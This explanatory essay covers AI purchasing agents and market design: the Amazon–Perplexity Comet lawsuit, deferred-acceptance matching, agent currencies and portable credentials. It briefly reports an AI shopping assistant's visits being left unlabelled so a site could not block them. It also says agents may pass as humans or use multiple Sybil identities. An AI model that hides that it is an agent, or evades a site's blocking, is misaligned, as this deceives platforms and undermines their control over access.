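Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that the assistant sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. Before suing, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome, and Perplexity had declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and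 block them.

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity was partly about advertising. Amazon argued that it has to filter out AI visits before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity responded that Amazon wanted to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertisements, according to Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Both claims can be true, since a site that earns money by influencing shoppers loses some of it when software does the shopping, whether or not that software also causes security problems.

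In March 2026, a federal court in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission under the main US anti-hacking law, even if the customer had agreed. On 4 August, an appeals court lifted the ban. The law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and the appeals court held that this person was the user and the assistant was a tool. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court left its ruling in place.

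The ruling is narrow. It depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's, and the court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A court could treat the accounting firm's purchasing agent differently if the agent runs on a rented server and contacts sites directly, with no person at a browser.

Platforms can also still ban agents in their terms of service or block them technically. Ropes & Gray mentions an earlier case in which an appeals court found that hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles, was probably not breaking the anti-hacking law. LinkedIn then won on its contract terms, and hiQ received a $500,000 judgment against it and a permanent ban.

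The case also shows that when an agent identifies itself as an agent, its owner is easier to hold responsible, but the agent is easier to shut out. Unless platforms have to admit agents that identify themselves, perhaps for a reasonable fee, some agents will keep pretending to be people.

### Gathering customers or changing how they trade

If outside agents do get in, the company behind a popular assistant may become the new gatekeeper. Suppose half of all accounting firms find software through the same assistant, and it never asks the coding agent for a quote. The agent can still trade and is on every register, but it has lost half its market. The assistant would then hold the platform's most valuable position, between buyers and sellers, perhaps without the platform's duty to give refunds.

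Sangeet Paul Choudary, who writes about platform businesses, argues in *Agents - and their better half* (October 2026) that agents may change how markets coordinate as well as who gathers the customers. The distinction matters because a market that still works through ranked lists will tend to reward whoever controls the list. That control becomes less important if agents can arrange trades another way.

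Shahidi and colleagues describe one possibility. Sites such as Upwork tend to recommend the same few options to everybody, so some participants get too many offers and others get none. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a better method, called deferred acceptance, in 1962. Suppose two firms both want coding agent X, with Y as their second choice, and X prefers the second firm. Under deferred acceptance, both firms make X an offer, X turns down the first firm, and that firm then makes an offer to Y.

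1. Each firm makes an offer to its first choice, so X receives two.
2. X provisionally keeps the offer from the second firm and turns down the first.
3. The first firm makes an offer to Y, which keeps it.
4. When no firm has another offer to make, the provisional matches become final.

The first firm would still rather have coding agent X, but X would not leave the second firm for it. In the final matching, no firm and coding agent would both prefer each other to the partners they have. The firms also have no reason to lie about their preferences. But everyone has to rank a long list of partners, which is too much work for most people. An AI agent that knows what its principal wants could produce this ranking in seconds.

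This would make any single ranking less influential, since each firm's agent would use its own. But even if the agents exchange offers directly, a central organiser still has to decide who takes part and when the matches become final. The organiser would have less power than a platform that ranks sellers, but would need reliable identities just as much, because a coding agent with fifty Sybil identities could collect fifty offers and keep the best one.

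A platform may also survive but lose much of its power. If a purchasing agent can check six platforms as easily as one, none of them can charge much more than the others for the same protection. That depends on sellers being able to switch platforms too, and a seller that cannot take its ratings to another one is still tied to the first.

### Markets with a partial centre

A market can fall between having a single operator and having none by leaving trading to the agents and assigning a few jobs to an authority. Tomašev and colleagues propose building such economies deliberately, with a boundary between the agents' market and the human one.

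One way to create the boundary is to give agents their own currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading seems to have helped cause a sudden collapse in US share prices. If agents caused a similar collapse in their own currency, supervisors would have a chance to stop the losses from spreading to people's savings. The boundary cannot be complete, because the accounting firm needs a real program and the coding agent's owner wants real dollars. It is also hard to maintain, because no single company or government controls everywhere agents could trade outside it.

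The currency could also reduce the advantage that people with stronger agents had in Project Deal. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same budget for shared resources such as computing time, and letting their agents bid. Suppose two users each have 100 credits, and one pays 60 for a fast machine on Friday. The result passes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test if the winner prefers the machine and 40 credits, and the other user prefers to keep all 100. Equal budgets do not help people who have no agent, however, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a better agent may still bid more cleverly.

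The portable credential is probably the most useful part of the proposal for trust between strangers. A marketplace signs a statement that the coding agent has completed, say, 80 jobs, and the agent keeps it and shows it to buyers elsewhere. A buyer can check the signature and then decide whether to trust the marketplace. This would let a seller leave a platform without losing its record. The seller could also show only its good credentials, so buyers would need some way to find out about the bad ones.

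Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, and might even ban deals with unregistered agents. Tomašev and colleagues think that oversight would need AI agents to keep up with the number of transactions, but that those agents would not be enough without laws and institutions behind them.

An authority that can shut an agent out of every legal deal has more power to expel than eBay does. It doesn't have to rank sellers or take a share of their sales, and a court could review its decisions, but a mistake would be harder to escape. Having several credential issuers limits the damage, because a coding agent that loses one credential can still trade using the others, unless most buyers come to require the same one.
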